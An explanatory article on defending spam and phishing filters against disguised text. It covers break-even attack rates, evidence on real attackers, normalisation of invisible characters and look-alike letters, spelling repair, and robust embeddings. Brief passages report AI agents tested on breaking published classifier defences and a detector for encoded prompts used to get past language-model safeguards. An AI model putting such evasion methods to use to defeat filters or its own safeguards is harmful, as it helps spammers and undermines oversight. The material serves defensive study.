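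The choice of classifier is only as good as the estimate of how often attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a chart in which Kannan and colleagues compared their hardened image classifier with an undefended one. The hardened model was the better choice if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A third model was more accurate than the hardened one on plain images and more robust than the undefended one, but it was not the best of the three at any share of attacks.

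Kannan and colleagues measured 27.9% accuracy under attack, using searches of up to 10 steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, allowed up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The undefended model did about equally badly against that attack. With b at zero, p* is 100%, so the hardened model has no advantage at any share of attacks. Engstrom and colleagues tested models that Kannan's team had released, but Kannan's team said the original results came from other, unreleased models. Still, a defender who measures b with a weak attack can easily get a break-even share that is far too low.

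### Senders who react, and misses that cost more

The formula treats the share p as fixed, but it depends partly on which filter the defender uses. A disguised message is 20 times as likely as a plain one to get through the standard filter (40% against 2%), but only 2.5 times as likely to get through the hardened filter (10% against 4%). A defender who measures a share of 5% and keeps the standard filter therefore leaves spammers with a strong reason to disguise their messages. If the share then rises to 20%, the standard filter's miss rate will be 4.4 percentage points higher than the hardened filter's would have been.

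Installing the hardened filter can also lower recall. Suppose 10% of spam is disguised, and its senders switch to a new trick that both filters catch 60% of the time. The hardened filter's recall is then 92.4%, while the standard filter's would have been 94.2%. The hardened filter does worse because it catches 96% of plain spam, compared with 98% for the standard filter, and has no advantage against the new trick.

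Gilmer and colleagues want every threat model to specify who moves first and whether the game repeats. If attackers settle on a method that doesn't depend on the filter, the defender can collect examples and train on them, but if they see the filter first and fit their changes to it, there is no fixed set of examples to collect.

The formula also treats every missed message as equally harmful. If missing an attacked message does k times as much harm as missing a plain one, the break-even share becomes a / (a + k × b). In the worked example, this share falls from 6.25% to 0.66% when k is 10. When k is 100, it falls to 0.07%, so the hardened filter is justified even if only one message in 1,500 is attacked.

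Crime statistics suggest that a k of 10 is not outlandish. According to SecurityWeek, nearly a fifth of the roughly one million complaints the FBI received in 2025 were about phishing or spoofing. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier to divert a payment, isn't among the four most common types of complaint listed by CyberScoop. Yet the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) ranks it second by losses, at $3 billion. Phishing isn't among the ten costliest types, so its losses were below the $282 million lost to the tenth. The average loss per complaint was therefore more than ten times as high for business email compromise as for phishing.

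The FBI's figures count complaints rather than emails, and a phishing message may lead to a crime that the FBI files under another heading. An email from a fake supplier may also contain no disguised words. The figures support a large k for some kinds of message, but they don't show that disguised messages in particular do more harm.

### What the record of real attacks supports

Much of the disagreement about which attacker to prepare for concerns *gradients*. A model's gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the model's output. An attacker who can compute it can find a damaging edit with far less guesswork, but computing it normally requires access to the model's internal numbers, which makes this a white-box attack.

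Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attacks outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found none that stemmed from gradients or from the kind of altered inputs that researchers study. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which the company's experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 evasive pages from this work. The evasion techniques they found had been in use for decades.

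Apruzzese and colleagues' second case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending many test messages. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layers, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which message caused which reaction. A spammer has to get past every layer, whereas most research papers attack one model on its own. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 78 of them considered only deep learning.

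The third case was a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries (test submissions) as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, but the contest suggests that a real attacker might make 288 extra queries to finish sooner.

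In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined Microsoft machine-learning systems with millions of users. These engineers, who had full access to a deployed system, also judged simple attacks more likely than carefully computed ones and just as hard to defend against.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make a change that people can't perceive, and found no compelling example. Vandals who want a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, rather than having to slightly alter a given one. Gilmer and colleagues praised an earlier spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley because it targeted misspellings that spammers were using, even though it would still fail in the worst case.

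*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the access researchers assume attackers have with the access outsiders have in practice, using a survey of 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, where outsiders can reach the model and submit inputs, while 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. Over a third of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the published attacks in the paper's comparison needed.

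The survey probably understates how exposed email filters are. Grosse and colleagues note that respondents could report only the access they knew about, and that the real threat may be greater. Anyone can open a mailbox with a large provider and query its filter by sending test messages, even if the filter's builders never offered outsiders access.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models. They prefer cheaper measures, such as requiring users to register, retraining regularly so that attacks go stale, and checking random samples of decisions, which also limits how large p could plausibly be. In one of their cases, a spam filter made by Proofpoint wrote information about its decisions into email metadata. Someone used this information to build a copy of the filter, find messages that fooled the copy, and send them past the original. Raff and colleagues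 saw no need for a specific fix because Proofpoint's other layers were unaffected. They may be right about the product as a whole, but the case shows that a supposedly hidden model can leak enough information for an attacker to study it at leisure.

### What the record can't show

In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues' final answer on whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". It is hard to see how anyone could prove it from messages alone, which show the disguises senders used but little about how they found them. An email from a spammer who used gradients to discover that "fundnig" gets past a filter would look exactly like one from a spammer who made a lucky guess.

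The record of observed attacks also leaves out those that nobody noticed. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and that recipients had then reported. A phishing email that fooled both the filter and the reader would not have entered their data. The record may therefore be least likely to include the attackers a defender most needs to know about.

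An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which examines how Gmail classifies attachments, points out that an attacker could try random edits and keep whichever works best. Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo apply this kind of search to phishing pages in *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques*. Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, a defender should therefore consider the damage they can do by any technique.

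Gilmer and colleagues disagreed about whether a defence that raises a model's ordinary error rate should count as making it less secure. Most of them held that it should, because an attacker can keep sending unaltered inputs until one gets through, and a less accurate model lets more of them through. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, thought that the number of errors often matters less than how easy they are to find and repeat. A spammer needs only one misspelling that always works, even if it accounts for a tiny fraction of all possible messages. Goodfellow considered it unrealistically optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and unrealistically pessimistic to assume that one always is. Weighing the two cases by how often each occurs leads back to the break-even share, which is hard to estimate.

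Some who argue against expensive defences also expect the case for them to grow stronger. Raff and colleagues write that if a company improves only its standard security and its models' accuracy, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. Evtimov and colleagues warn that a defender who retrains on each new attack will have to keep retraining as the inputs change.

Capable AI makes this more pressing because it reduces the need for skilled human time, which the 2021 contest highlighted. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences for image classifiers on their own. An agent received a defence's description and code, and had to write a program that produced images the defence would misclassify. On 51 implementations from real research projects, one agent succeeded 13% of the time and the best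 succeeded 21% of the time. The agent that had scored 13% reached 75% on 24 tidier implementations written for teaching.

Models have improved a great deal since then, so these rates are probably a lower bound on what current models can do. The agents had the defence's code, which a spammer usually lacks, and they attacked images instead of text. But specialists had been publishing papers about this kind of work, and once software can do it, a spammer no longer has to hire a specialist.

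Criminals use AI, but published figures don't show whether they use it to search for weaknesses in filters. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the FBI's complaint centre counted 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. For the reasons above, a defender who waits for proof of automated searches may never find it in the messages themselves.

Observed attacks are still the better starting point for a bulk spam filter, because they are certain to occur and a filter that misses them fails its users every day. But defending only against them is not enough. A defender can include every observed disguise in the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, add the obvious variations, and test how much recall falls when an attacker searches that set for ways past the filter. If recall falls a lot, the filter works well only as long as attackers keep doing what they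 do now.

AI helps attackers more with expertise than with querying the filter. An AI agent that attacks a filter remotely still has to send messages and find out which ones arrive. Limits on testing therefore still help somewhat, particularly where the filter's response is slow or ambiguous. They don't protect against an attacker who has a copy of the filter.

### Writing the threat model down

A written threat model makes these assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them. Besides the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, Gilmer and colleagues include the order in which attacker and defender act. Apruzzese and colleagues want the threat model to cover the whole system and the resources required, including human effort. The illustrative answers below add detail to the earlier sketch of the loan spammer and compare that attacker with a well-funded intruder who wants to get into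 one company.

| Question | Bulk spammer | Well-funded intruder |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | Thousands of offers in inboxes | One employee opens one message |
| What must stay intact? | The offer and a working phone number | A believable request and a working link |
| What can the attacker change? | Any wording, plus the sending address | The same, with text tailored to the reader |
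| What does the attacker know? | That the filter weighs words, and which test messages arrived | Which product the company uses, and perhaps how it works inside |
| How much testing is possible? | A few dozen messages per account | Unlimited on a private copy, little on the target |
| Who moves first? | The spammer reuses a trick until delivery drops | The intruder studies the current filter, then attacks |
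| What can the attacker spend? | Less than the campaign will earn | Months of expert work |
| What does one miss cost the defender? | Usually an annoyed user | Possibly stolen data or a large payment |
| Is there an easier way in? | Text messages or social media | A stolen password or a phone call |

If stealing a password is easier than evading the filter, a company may gain more from better login security than from a hardened classifier. Raff and colleagues think robust models are most clearly worthwhile for governments, banks and firms that supply models to many other companies. They say the same of products that customers can install and take apart, because those customers effectively have white-box access.

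Defenses against the two attackers also need different measurements. For the bulk spammer, average recall is a reasonable guide, and a designer can use the break-even share to choose between two filters. The intruder needs only one success. If a filter catches 90% of attacked messages and the intruder sends 20 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, assuming independent attempts. Even at 99% recall, the chance is 18%. An intruder who learns from each failure will do better.

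Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system, and suggested blocking a source after several bad inputs. If the filter stops an attacker after five attempts, the success rate falls from 88% to 41%. The limit has to apply to each target as well as each sender, because an attacker with months to work can easily register 20 addresses.

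## Undoing the disguise before classification

A filter can reverse many disguises before the message reaches the classifier. This *normalisation* rewrites text into a standard form, so that "f-u-n-d-i-n-g" becomes "funding". It suits bulk spam well because most of the steps are quick. But legitimate mail goes through the same steps, and each step damages some of that mail.

### One sentence, step by step

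Suppose the sender of the invented loan offer disguises four of its five words. The sender replaces the "a" in "fast" with a Cyrillic "а", inserts the invisible tag character from the 2026 phishing campaign into "funding", puts spaces between the letters of "approved", and swaps two letters in "today". The sender writes the two special characters as HTML codes, which mail programs convert when they display the message. The scores below use the earlier weights and count unknown tokens as zero. The symbol ▯ marks the invisible character.

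| Step | Text afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | `F&#1072;st fun&#917536;ding a p p r o v e d, reply tdoay` | −0.3 |
| Decode the message | Fаst fun▯ding a p p r o v e d, reply tdoay | 0.1 |
| Remove invisible characters | Fаst funding a p p r o v e d, reply tdoay | 2.2 |
| Map homoglyphs to plain letters | Fast funding a p p r o v e d, reply tdoay | 2.8 |
| Rejoin spaced-out letters | Fast funding approved, reply tdoay | 4.0 |
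| Correct spelling | Fast funding approved, reply today | 4.3 |

The threshold is 3.0, so the filter blocks the message once it rejoins the letters. Spelling correction, the riskiest step, doesn't change the result here, but it would have mattered if the sender had misspelled "funding" instead.

Decoding also has to reverse encodings such as Base64, which represents any data with 64 plain characters, and delete HTML comments, which a spammer can place in the middle of a word. Careless decoding can damage the text. If the software deletes a table's formatting without replacing it, the words in neighbouring cells run together.

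### Invisible characters

Microsoft (2026) advises defenders to remove tag characters and other invisible characters before looking for suspicious words. Text-message filters need this step too, because invisible characters arrived intact when Salman and colleagues sent them to real phones.

Removing every tag character turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into the same plain flag. This matters little to a spam filter, but a moderator of football comments may need to know which country a comment insults. Removing invisible characters does more damage in languages that use them in ordinary spelling. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character and "names of" without it. "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala also needs one. For identifiers such as domain names, the Consortium recommends allowing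 these characters only where they normally affect how the text looks. A filter could follow the same rule, keeping the character in the Persian word and removing it from an English word such as "funding".

When a cleaning step exactly reverses a change, it protects against the worst version of the attack as well as the common one. If the filter deletes every invisible character, all the versions of "funding" that differ only in those characters become one string with one score, so a spammer gains nothing by searching for the best place to insert them. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests programs that judge whether AI wrote a text. With invisible characters inserted, one detector wrongly attributed 98.5% of human texts to AI. After cleaning, the figure was 1.0%. But the filter removes only the characters on its list, so any other invisible character still has its full effect.

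### Look-alike letters

The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of *confusables*, characters that people could mistake for one another. Each entry maps a character to a standard look-alike, so Cyrillic а becomes Latin a. To compare two strings, software reduces each to a *skeleton* by separating accents from letters, deleting invisible characters, replacing each character that has an entry in the table, and separating accents again. The strings are confusable if their skeletons match.

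The Unicode Consortium intends skeletons for comparison and likens them to a hashcode, an internal label that nobody is supposed to read. Feeding them to a classifier as ordinary text departs from that purpose and can produce odd results. In the Consortium's example, the digit 1 becomes the letter l, which would garble a price or a phone number.

The order of the steps matters too. Another Unicode procedure, NFKC, replaces stylistic variants with ordinary characters, such as a bold mathematical "f" with a plain one. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, gives the example of the long s (ſ) used in old printing. The confusables table changes it to f, which it looks like, while NFKC changes it to s, the letter it represents. So "teſt" becomes "teft" if the table is applied first and "test" if NFKC is.

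Converting everything to Latin letters also damages text in other alphabets. The Russian word "оса" (wasp) would become the Latin string "oca". One remedy is to convert letters only in words that mix alphabets. M3AAWG's *Unicode Abuse Overview and Tutorial* (2016) describes a switch from Latin to Cyrillic within one part of a domain name as suspicious, but accepts certain mixtures of Latin with Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. A filter that converts only mixed words would repair "Fаst" and leave "оса" alone. It would miss a word made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "ѕсоре" for "scope", unless it also checked the alphabet of the neighbouring words.

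The table also has gaps. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo lists look-alikes missing from the table. In *Who does confusable detection actually protect?*, the same developer argues that the Consortium first addressed threats to domain names in Latin letters, leaving other scripts less well covered.

A longer table isn't necessarily better. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the full Unicode table removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, while a shorter, hand-picked table removed 61.8%. But on one collection of texts, the full table altered 15% of the untouched documents, compared with 3% for the short one, and it made four of the nine detectors mislabel more human writing as AI-written. The short table caused no such increase. The full table also failed to restore detection of AI-written text, perhaps because its replacements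 produced spellings that were rare in the detectors' training data.

A rule that rejoins neighbouring single letters repairs "a p p r o v e d", but it also turns "Is plan B a good idea?" into "Is plan Ba good idea?" It leaves "fun ding" split because both pieces are longer than one letter.

### Ten disguises on Facebook

In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) tested several of these steps on *engagement bait*, Facebook posts that press readers to like, comment or share. They compiled ten kinds of perturbation from earlier research and disguised public posts, and matched each with a defence.

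| Perturbation | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A character between all letters | l.i.k.e | Alternating Characters Defense |
| Spaces between all letters | l i k e | Alternating Characters Defense |
| Invisible characters between all letters | like (looks unchanged) | Alternating Characters Defense |
| Look-alike letters | lîke | Unicode Canonicalization |
| Several characters that together resemble a letter | `SH/\RE` | Unicode Canonicalization |
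| Stray punctuation | lik,e | Continuous Word2Vec |
| Stray spaces | lik e | Continuous Word2Vec |
| A neighbouring key | lime | Continuous Word2Vec |
| Swapped letters | sahre | Continuous Word2Vec |
| Repeated or missing vowels | likee | Continuous Word2Vec |

The Alternating Characters Defense first joins neighbouring single characters throughout the post. It then looks for words in which at least half the characters are neither letters nor digits, typically with the same mark in every other position, and deletes the mark. Applied literally, the one-half threshold would miss "l.i.k.e", where three of the seven characters are dots, so the software presumably rounds down. The mark must also appear at least twice, so the rule misses a single invisible character in "funding". *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on another detector of AI-written text, avoids that gap by deleting every character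 that Unicode classes as a format character.

Unicode Canonicalization uses the confusables table plus 38 character combinations that stand for single letters, such as "()" for o. In a post about programming, it could turn "print()" into "printo".

*Continuous Word2Vec* (CW2V) leaves a misspelling in place but tries to give it an embedding close to the original word's. Bhalerao and colleagues grouped the words in their training posts by spelling and picked one at random from each group, about 385 in all. They then described every word by its similarity to each of these:

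str_sim(a, b) = min(length of a, length of b) / L(a, b), if a and b differ

str_sim(a, b) = 2 × min(length of a, length of b), if they are the same

The similarity between two words is the length of the shorter one divided by L, the edit distance between them. Suppose "fund" is one of the 385 words. "Funding" is three insertions away and "fund" has four letters, so their similarity is 4/3, or 1.33. The misspelling "fundnig" also gets 1.33, while "meeting" gets 4/6, or 0.67. A small neural network takes a word's list of similarities and learns to predict the lists for words that appear near it. The network's first layer turns the word's list into an embedding of 200 numbers, so the embedding reflects both spelling and context.

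The baseline, FastText, builds embeddings from character n-grams, which are short runs of letters such as "fun" and "und". For dictionary words, the correlation between edit distance and distance between embeddings was 0.77 with CW2V and 0.05 with FastText. But FastText handled stray spaces better.

Bhalerao and colleagues then averaged the embeddings of the words in each post and trained a logistic regression to recognise engagement bait. To simulate an attack, they disguised every word longer than two characters in the test posts, choosing at random among the ten kinds of disguise. In the paper's headline figures, the AUC of the full CW2V pipeline fell from 0.70 to 0.67, while FastText's fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The detailed results differ slightly and include more combinations.

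| Classifier | AUC, original posts | AUC, disguised posts |
|---|---|---|
| CW2V with both rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| FastText alone | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| FastText with both rules | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| BERT alone | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with both rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |

By the headline figures, CW2V's AUC is 0.06 lower on plain posts and 0.03 higher on disguised ones, so CW2V is the better choice only if more than about two thirds of posts (0.06/0.09) are disguised. By the detailed figures, the threshold is 58%. Both thresholds are rough, because AUC compares pairs of posts, and the AUC on a mixture isn't exactly the weighted average of the two separate AUCs. In a real mixture, the classifier often has to rank a disguised bait post against a plain harmless one, and neither test measured such pairs.

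The headline comparison is also between a pipeline with the two rules and one without them. The rules were the simplest part of the design and the most useful. Adding them to FastText raised its AUC on disguised posts by 0.09, with no measurable loss on plain posts. FastText with the rules beat CW2V on both kinds of post, so it would be the better choice whatever share of posts is disguised.

The test favours the rules because the attacks came from the same list of ten kinds that the researchers had designed their defences for. A spammer who knew the rules would use only the five kinds they don't address. Bhalerao and colleagues also warn that some people disguise text to protect themselves from surveillance, and that defenders should consider the harm to these people before using such a pipeline.

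### Repairing spelling as inference

A misspelling often has several plausible originals. Bhalerao and colleagues counted 26 dictionary words that are one edit away from "like".

In 2005, Lee and Ng, in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, treated the repair as a problem of inference. Given the characters o that arrived, they looked for the intended text x that maximises

P(x) × P(o | x)

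P(x) is the probability of the text in ordinary email, and P(o | x) is the probability that a sender who means x will write o. A hidden Markov model calculates both by moving through hidden states, which here are the letters of the intended words. Lee and Ng built theirs from a dictionary of 45,475 words. At each step the model can move to the next letter and produce a character for it, stay on the current letter and produce an extra character, or skip a letter. "Today" becomes "tdoay" if the model produces t, adds an extra d, produces o, skips the d, and then produces a and y. Each move has a probability, and a search algorithm looks for the most probable path.

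Lee and Ng had only 160 lines of hand-corrected spam to learn from, so they estimated the probability of a substitution partly from how alike two characters look or sound. This lets the model handle a "<" in place of a "c" even if no training line contains that substitution.

The model correctly repaired 796 of 849 disguised words in real spam, or 93.8%. Most of its mistakes came from forcing unfamiliar text into dictionary words. "Kournikova" became "our nikolai", "panasonic" became "pan sonic", and "dieting", a word that may well help a filter identify spam, became "editing". A disguised "bad credit" became "baird credit". Lee and Ng added a second model that accepts any likely sequence of letters. It got 80 of 162 words outside the dictionary right, but the share of disguised words correctly repaired fell to 92.0%.

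The original model processed about 240 characters a second, so a 2,400-character message took about ten seconds. Lee et al. later reduced the number of states greatly while keeping accuracy high, in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used a neural network to correct misspellings before classification. The network reads the whole sentence and predicts the correct words. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so it receives the same input for "tdoay" as for "today".

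Pruthi and colleagues placed this recogniser in front of a BERT model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could add, drop, swap or mistype letters inside words, and tried every such change until the label flipped. The table shows BERT's accuracy with different defences, including three ways of handling words the recogniser doesn't know.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
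|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on attacked examples | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, a spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words left as they are | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, larger model for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words replaced with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The last version protected BERT best, although it got 10.6% of words wrong, against 6.9% for the version with a larger model. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by *sensitivity*, the number of different outputs an attacker can get from the recogniser divided by the number of misspellings tried. Sensitivity was about 11% when "a" replaced unknown words, 15% with the larger model and 30% when unknown words stayed as they were. An attacker searching for a damaging misspelling has fewer options if most misspellings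 produce the same few outputs.

Replacing unknown words can reduce accuracy on other tasks. On a test of whether two sentences meant the same thing, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because the recogniser changed some correctly spelled names.

On the film reviews, the best version loses 2.0 points on plain text and gains 29.2 under the one-edit attack, so the break-even share is 6.4%. Accuracy on a mix of plain and attacked text is exactly the weighted average of the accuracies on each, so this estimate avoids the problem with AUC. But the 29.2-point gain was measured against an attacker who tries every permitted edit. Chance misspellings do less damage to the undefended model, so the recogniser has less to restore and the break-even share for them is probably higher.

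Several later methods avoid choosing a single correct word. In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones, Jia and colleagues grouped words with their possible misspellings and gave each group one token, and the later RETVec builds tolerance of misspellings into the embedding. Sperduti and Moreo found a lack of new methods since large language models arrived, probably because experiments with such models are costly. Researchers still use Pruthi and colleagues' attack as a test, for example in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025).

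### Misspellings that follow sound

A simple spelling corrector looks for the dictionary word that takes the fewest edits to reach. This works for typing slips, but people who spell by sound may change several letters in a word. "Bizness" is three edits from "business" and only two from "fitness". They may also write a different real word. A corrector that checks words against a dictionary would leave "lone" unchanged in "business lone" because it is a real word.

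Soundex, an old scheme for indexing words by sound, gives "bizness" and "business" the same code, as it does "lone" and "loan". Correctors that rely on edit distance don't use this similarity in sound, and those trained on random typing errors, such as Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser, don't learn it. Their recogniser also needs the first letter to be right, so it fails on "fone". The lack of phonetic information is probably part of the reason the corrector NeuSpell helped so little against the misspellings that Le and colleagues had mined from real comments.

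Lee and Ng's model accounts for the sound of individual characters, so it can treat "Sialis" as a disguised "Cialis". But sound alone can't distinguish "lone" from "loan", so a corrector also needs to use the surrounding words. Even then, there may be no single correct form to restore. Sperduti and Moreo cite "labor" and "labour", which are both correct, and note that correction can erase traces of dialect that some tasks need.

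### Reading the message as an image

A filter can also start from what the recipient sees. *VBSF* (2025) describes a spam filter that renders each email as an image. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the words in the image for two text classifiers, one using naive Bayes and the other a decision tree, which sorts messages by a series of tests. An image-recognition network, VGG-19, labels the image using features such as colour and layout. A logistic regression combines the three labels into a final decision.

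The data came mostly from public collections and contained 4,009 legitimate messages and 3,800 spam messages. Using the OCR text instead of the HTML source raised naive Bayes accuracy from 94% to 96% and decision tree accuracy from 95% to 97%. The complete filter reached 98.3%, with a reported false positive rate of 1.2% and a false negative rate of 0.5%. These three figures add up to 100%, so the error rates appear to be shares of all messages. If so, and if the test set had the same mix as the whole collection, the filter wrongly flagged about 2.3% of legitimate mail.

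These results are weak evidence about disguises, because the researchers altered only a few of the emails. But rendering an email as an image and reading it with OCR removes some disguises without needing a list of them. OCR software set to English will usually read a Cyrillic а as a Latin one, and hidden text doesn't appear in the image. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found long invisible strings of random characters in 58 phishing emails, 15% of those it examined.

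The image still shows "tdoay" and "a p p r o v e d" as the sender wrote them, so the filter still needs the later cleaning steps. OCR also gives attackers a new target. *When Vision Fails* (2023) misleads OCR by making small changes to the rendered text with Unicode's combining marks, which add accents and similar signs to letters.

The *VBSF* paper doesn't report running time or computing requirements. The filter has to render each email, run OCR and put the image through a large neural network, which takes far more computation than looking up characters in a table. *Dyslexify* (2025) raises the same objection to OCR as a defence for image classifiers, since it adds overhead to every input. Rendering may also involve downloading images from the sender's server, which can reveal to a spammer that the message arrived. A large provider might therefore use OCR only on messages that faster checks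 can't classify confidently. Microsoft says its email filter can take a picture of a message and analyse the text in it, but doesn't say how often it does this.

### Erasing the disguise or keeping it as evidence

Cleaning a message can destroy the evidence that somebody disguised it. Microsoft recommends treating tag characters as a strong sign of abuse, except in flag emoji. ActiveCampaign, which relayed the loan emails, told Microsoft that its system treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious.

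Most disguises are harder to tell from ordinary email, which contains plenty of typing errors, emoticons and strange web addresses that look much like disguises. Lee and Ng tried to detect disguised lines of email without repairing them, using four measurements, including the number of symbols inside words and the number of words missing from the dictionary. They were right 70% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Comparing two hidden Markov models, one for disguised text and one for ordinary text, raised accuracy to 84%.

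Unusually short tokens are another warning sign, because tokenisers split unfamiliar strings into small pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) used this in *Broken-Token* to detect prompts encoded to get past language models' safeguards. In one example, 613 characters of English took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places along the alphabet, the same text took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. A threshold between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, separated encoded from ordinary prompts with at least 99% accuracy.

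Those prompts consisted entirely of encoded text, but a spammer may disguise only one word in a hundred, which barely changes the average number of characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest measuring a few tokens at a time instead. If a tokeniser splits "fundnig" into "fund", "n" and "ig", the word averages 2.3 characters per token and falls below the threshold. But many surnames and order numbers would probably fall below it too. The main test also used English prompts rather than email, and the method misclassifies Chinese and Arabic as encoded text unless a second tokeniser is first used to tell them apart from it.

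A filter can give the classifier the cleaned text along with a record of what it changed, such as how many invisible characters it removed and how many words mixed alphabets. Suppose the invented filter adds 1.5 to the score for an invisible character inside an English word. The disguised loan offer then scores 5.8 after cleaning, while the plain offer scores 4.3, so the disguise makes the message easier to catch. As long as signs of disguise can only raise the score, a spammer can't use them to get a message through.

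The same choice comes up in training. An earlier version of the detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* cleaned both its training texts and the texts it classified. Cleaning the training texts turned out to remove disguised examples that the model could have learned from, so the current version trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it classifies. A word-counting filter may do better with cleaned training data, because every "f-u-n-d-i-n-g" in reported spam then counts towards the weight of "funding".

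## Representing words so that a misspelling changes little

A spelling corrector must choose one word and sometimes chooses wrongly, as when Lee and Ng's model turned "dieting" into "editing". A classifier can do without a corrector if "fundnig" gets an embedding close to that of "funding", because the rest of the model then treats the two words almost alike. Continuous Word2Vec was an attempt at this. It is difficult because the embeddings of "finding" and "funding" must stay far apart, even though "finding" is only one edit from "funding" and "fundnig" is two.

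### Overlapping letter sequences

A classifier can recognise part of a misspelled word by looking at *character n-grams*, the overlapping runs of n letters inside each word. "Funding" contains five three-letter runs: fun, und, ndi, din and ing. Replacing the "d" with a "b" gives "funbing", which keeps fun and ing. One substitution changes at most three runs, so longer words keep a larger share of theirs. "Congratulations" keeps at least ten of its 13 runs, while "loan" has only two and loses both when it is written as "l0an".

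| Spelling | Runs of "funding" that survive |
|---|---|
| funbing | fun, ing |
| fundnig | fun, und |
| fun ding | fun, din, ing |
| fumdimg | none |
| f.u.n.d.i.n.g | none |

"Fumdimg" changes only two letters of "funding", but every three-letter run in the word includes at least one of them. Only three of the 21 possible pairs of letters in "funding" break every run this way. Changing two letters at random will therefore usually leave at least one run intact, but a spammer who knows about the runs can always choose a pair that breaks them all.

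Transformers also work with pieces of words, but their pieces don't overlap, so one changed letter can change how the whole word is split. Altıntaş and colleagues found in *TokSuite* that typing errors tend to do more harm with tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens than with those that use smaller pieces.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that replacing random characters changed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting random words at the same rate. They also tested how well nine embedding models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. By their fitted curves, the models kept about 86% of their original score when 10% of the words were missing, but only 42 to 57% when 10% of the characters were wrong. Part of that gap arises because wrong characters affect more words. When 10% of characters are wrong, about 41%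 of five-letter words contain at least one error.

The nine models reacted almost identically to missing words but quite differently to wrong characters, so a designer can't assume that one transformer will withstand misspellings just because a similar one did.

### RETVec: from characters to 256 numbers

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system that calculates a word's embedding directly from its characters, so it needs no vocabulary and can embed any word.

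RETVec takes up to 16 characters of a word and looks up the Unicode number of each (97 for Latin "a", 1072 for Cyrillic "а"). It writes each number as 24 binary digits, or bits, which turns the word into 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones. A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) converts these into the 256 numbers of the embedding.

Letters that look alike can differ in more bits than letters that don't. Latin "a" and its Cyrillic lookalike differ in four bits, while "a" and "q" differ in only one. Adding a letter at the start of a word also shifts every later letter by one position. The network has to learn to ignore these shifts and the differences in bits between lookalike letters.

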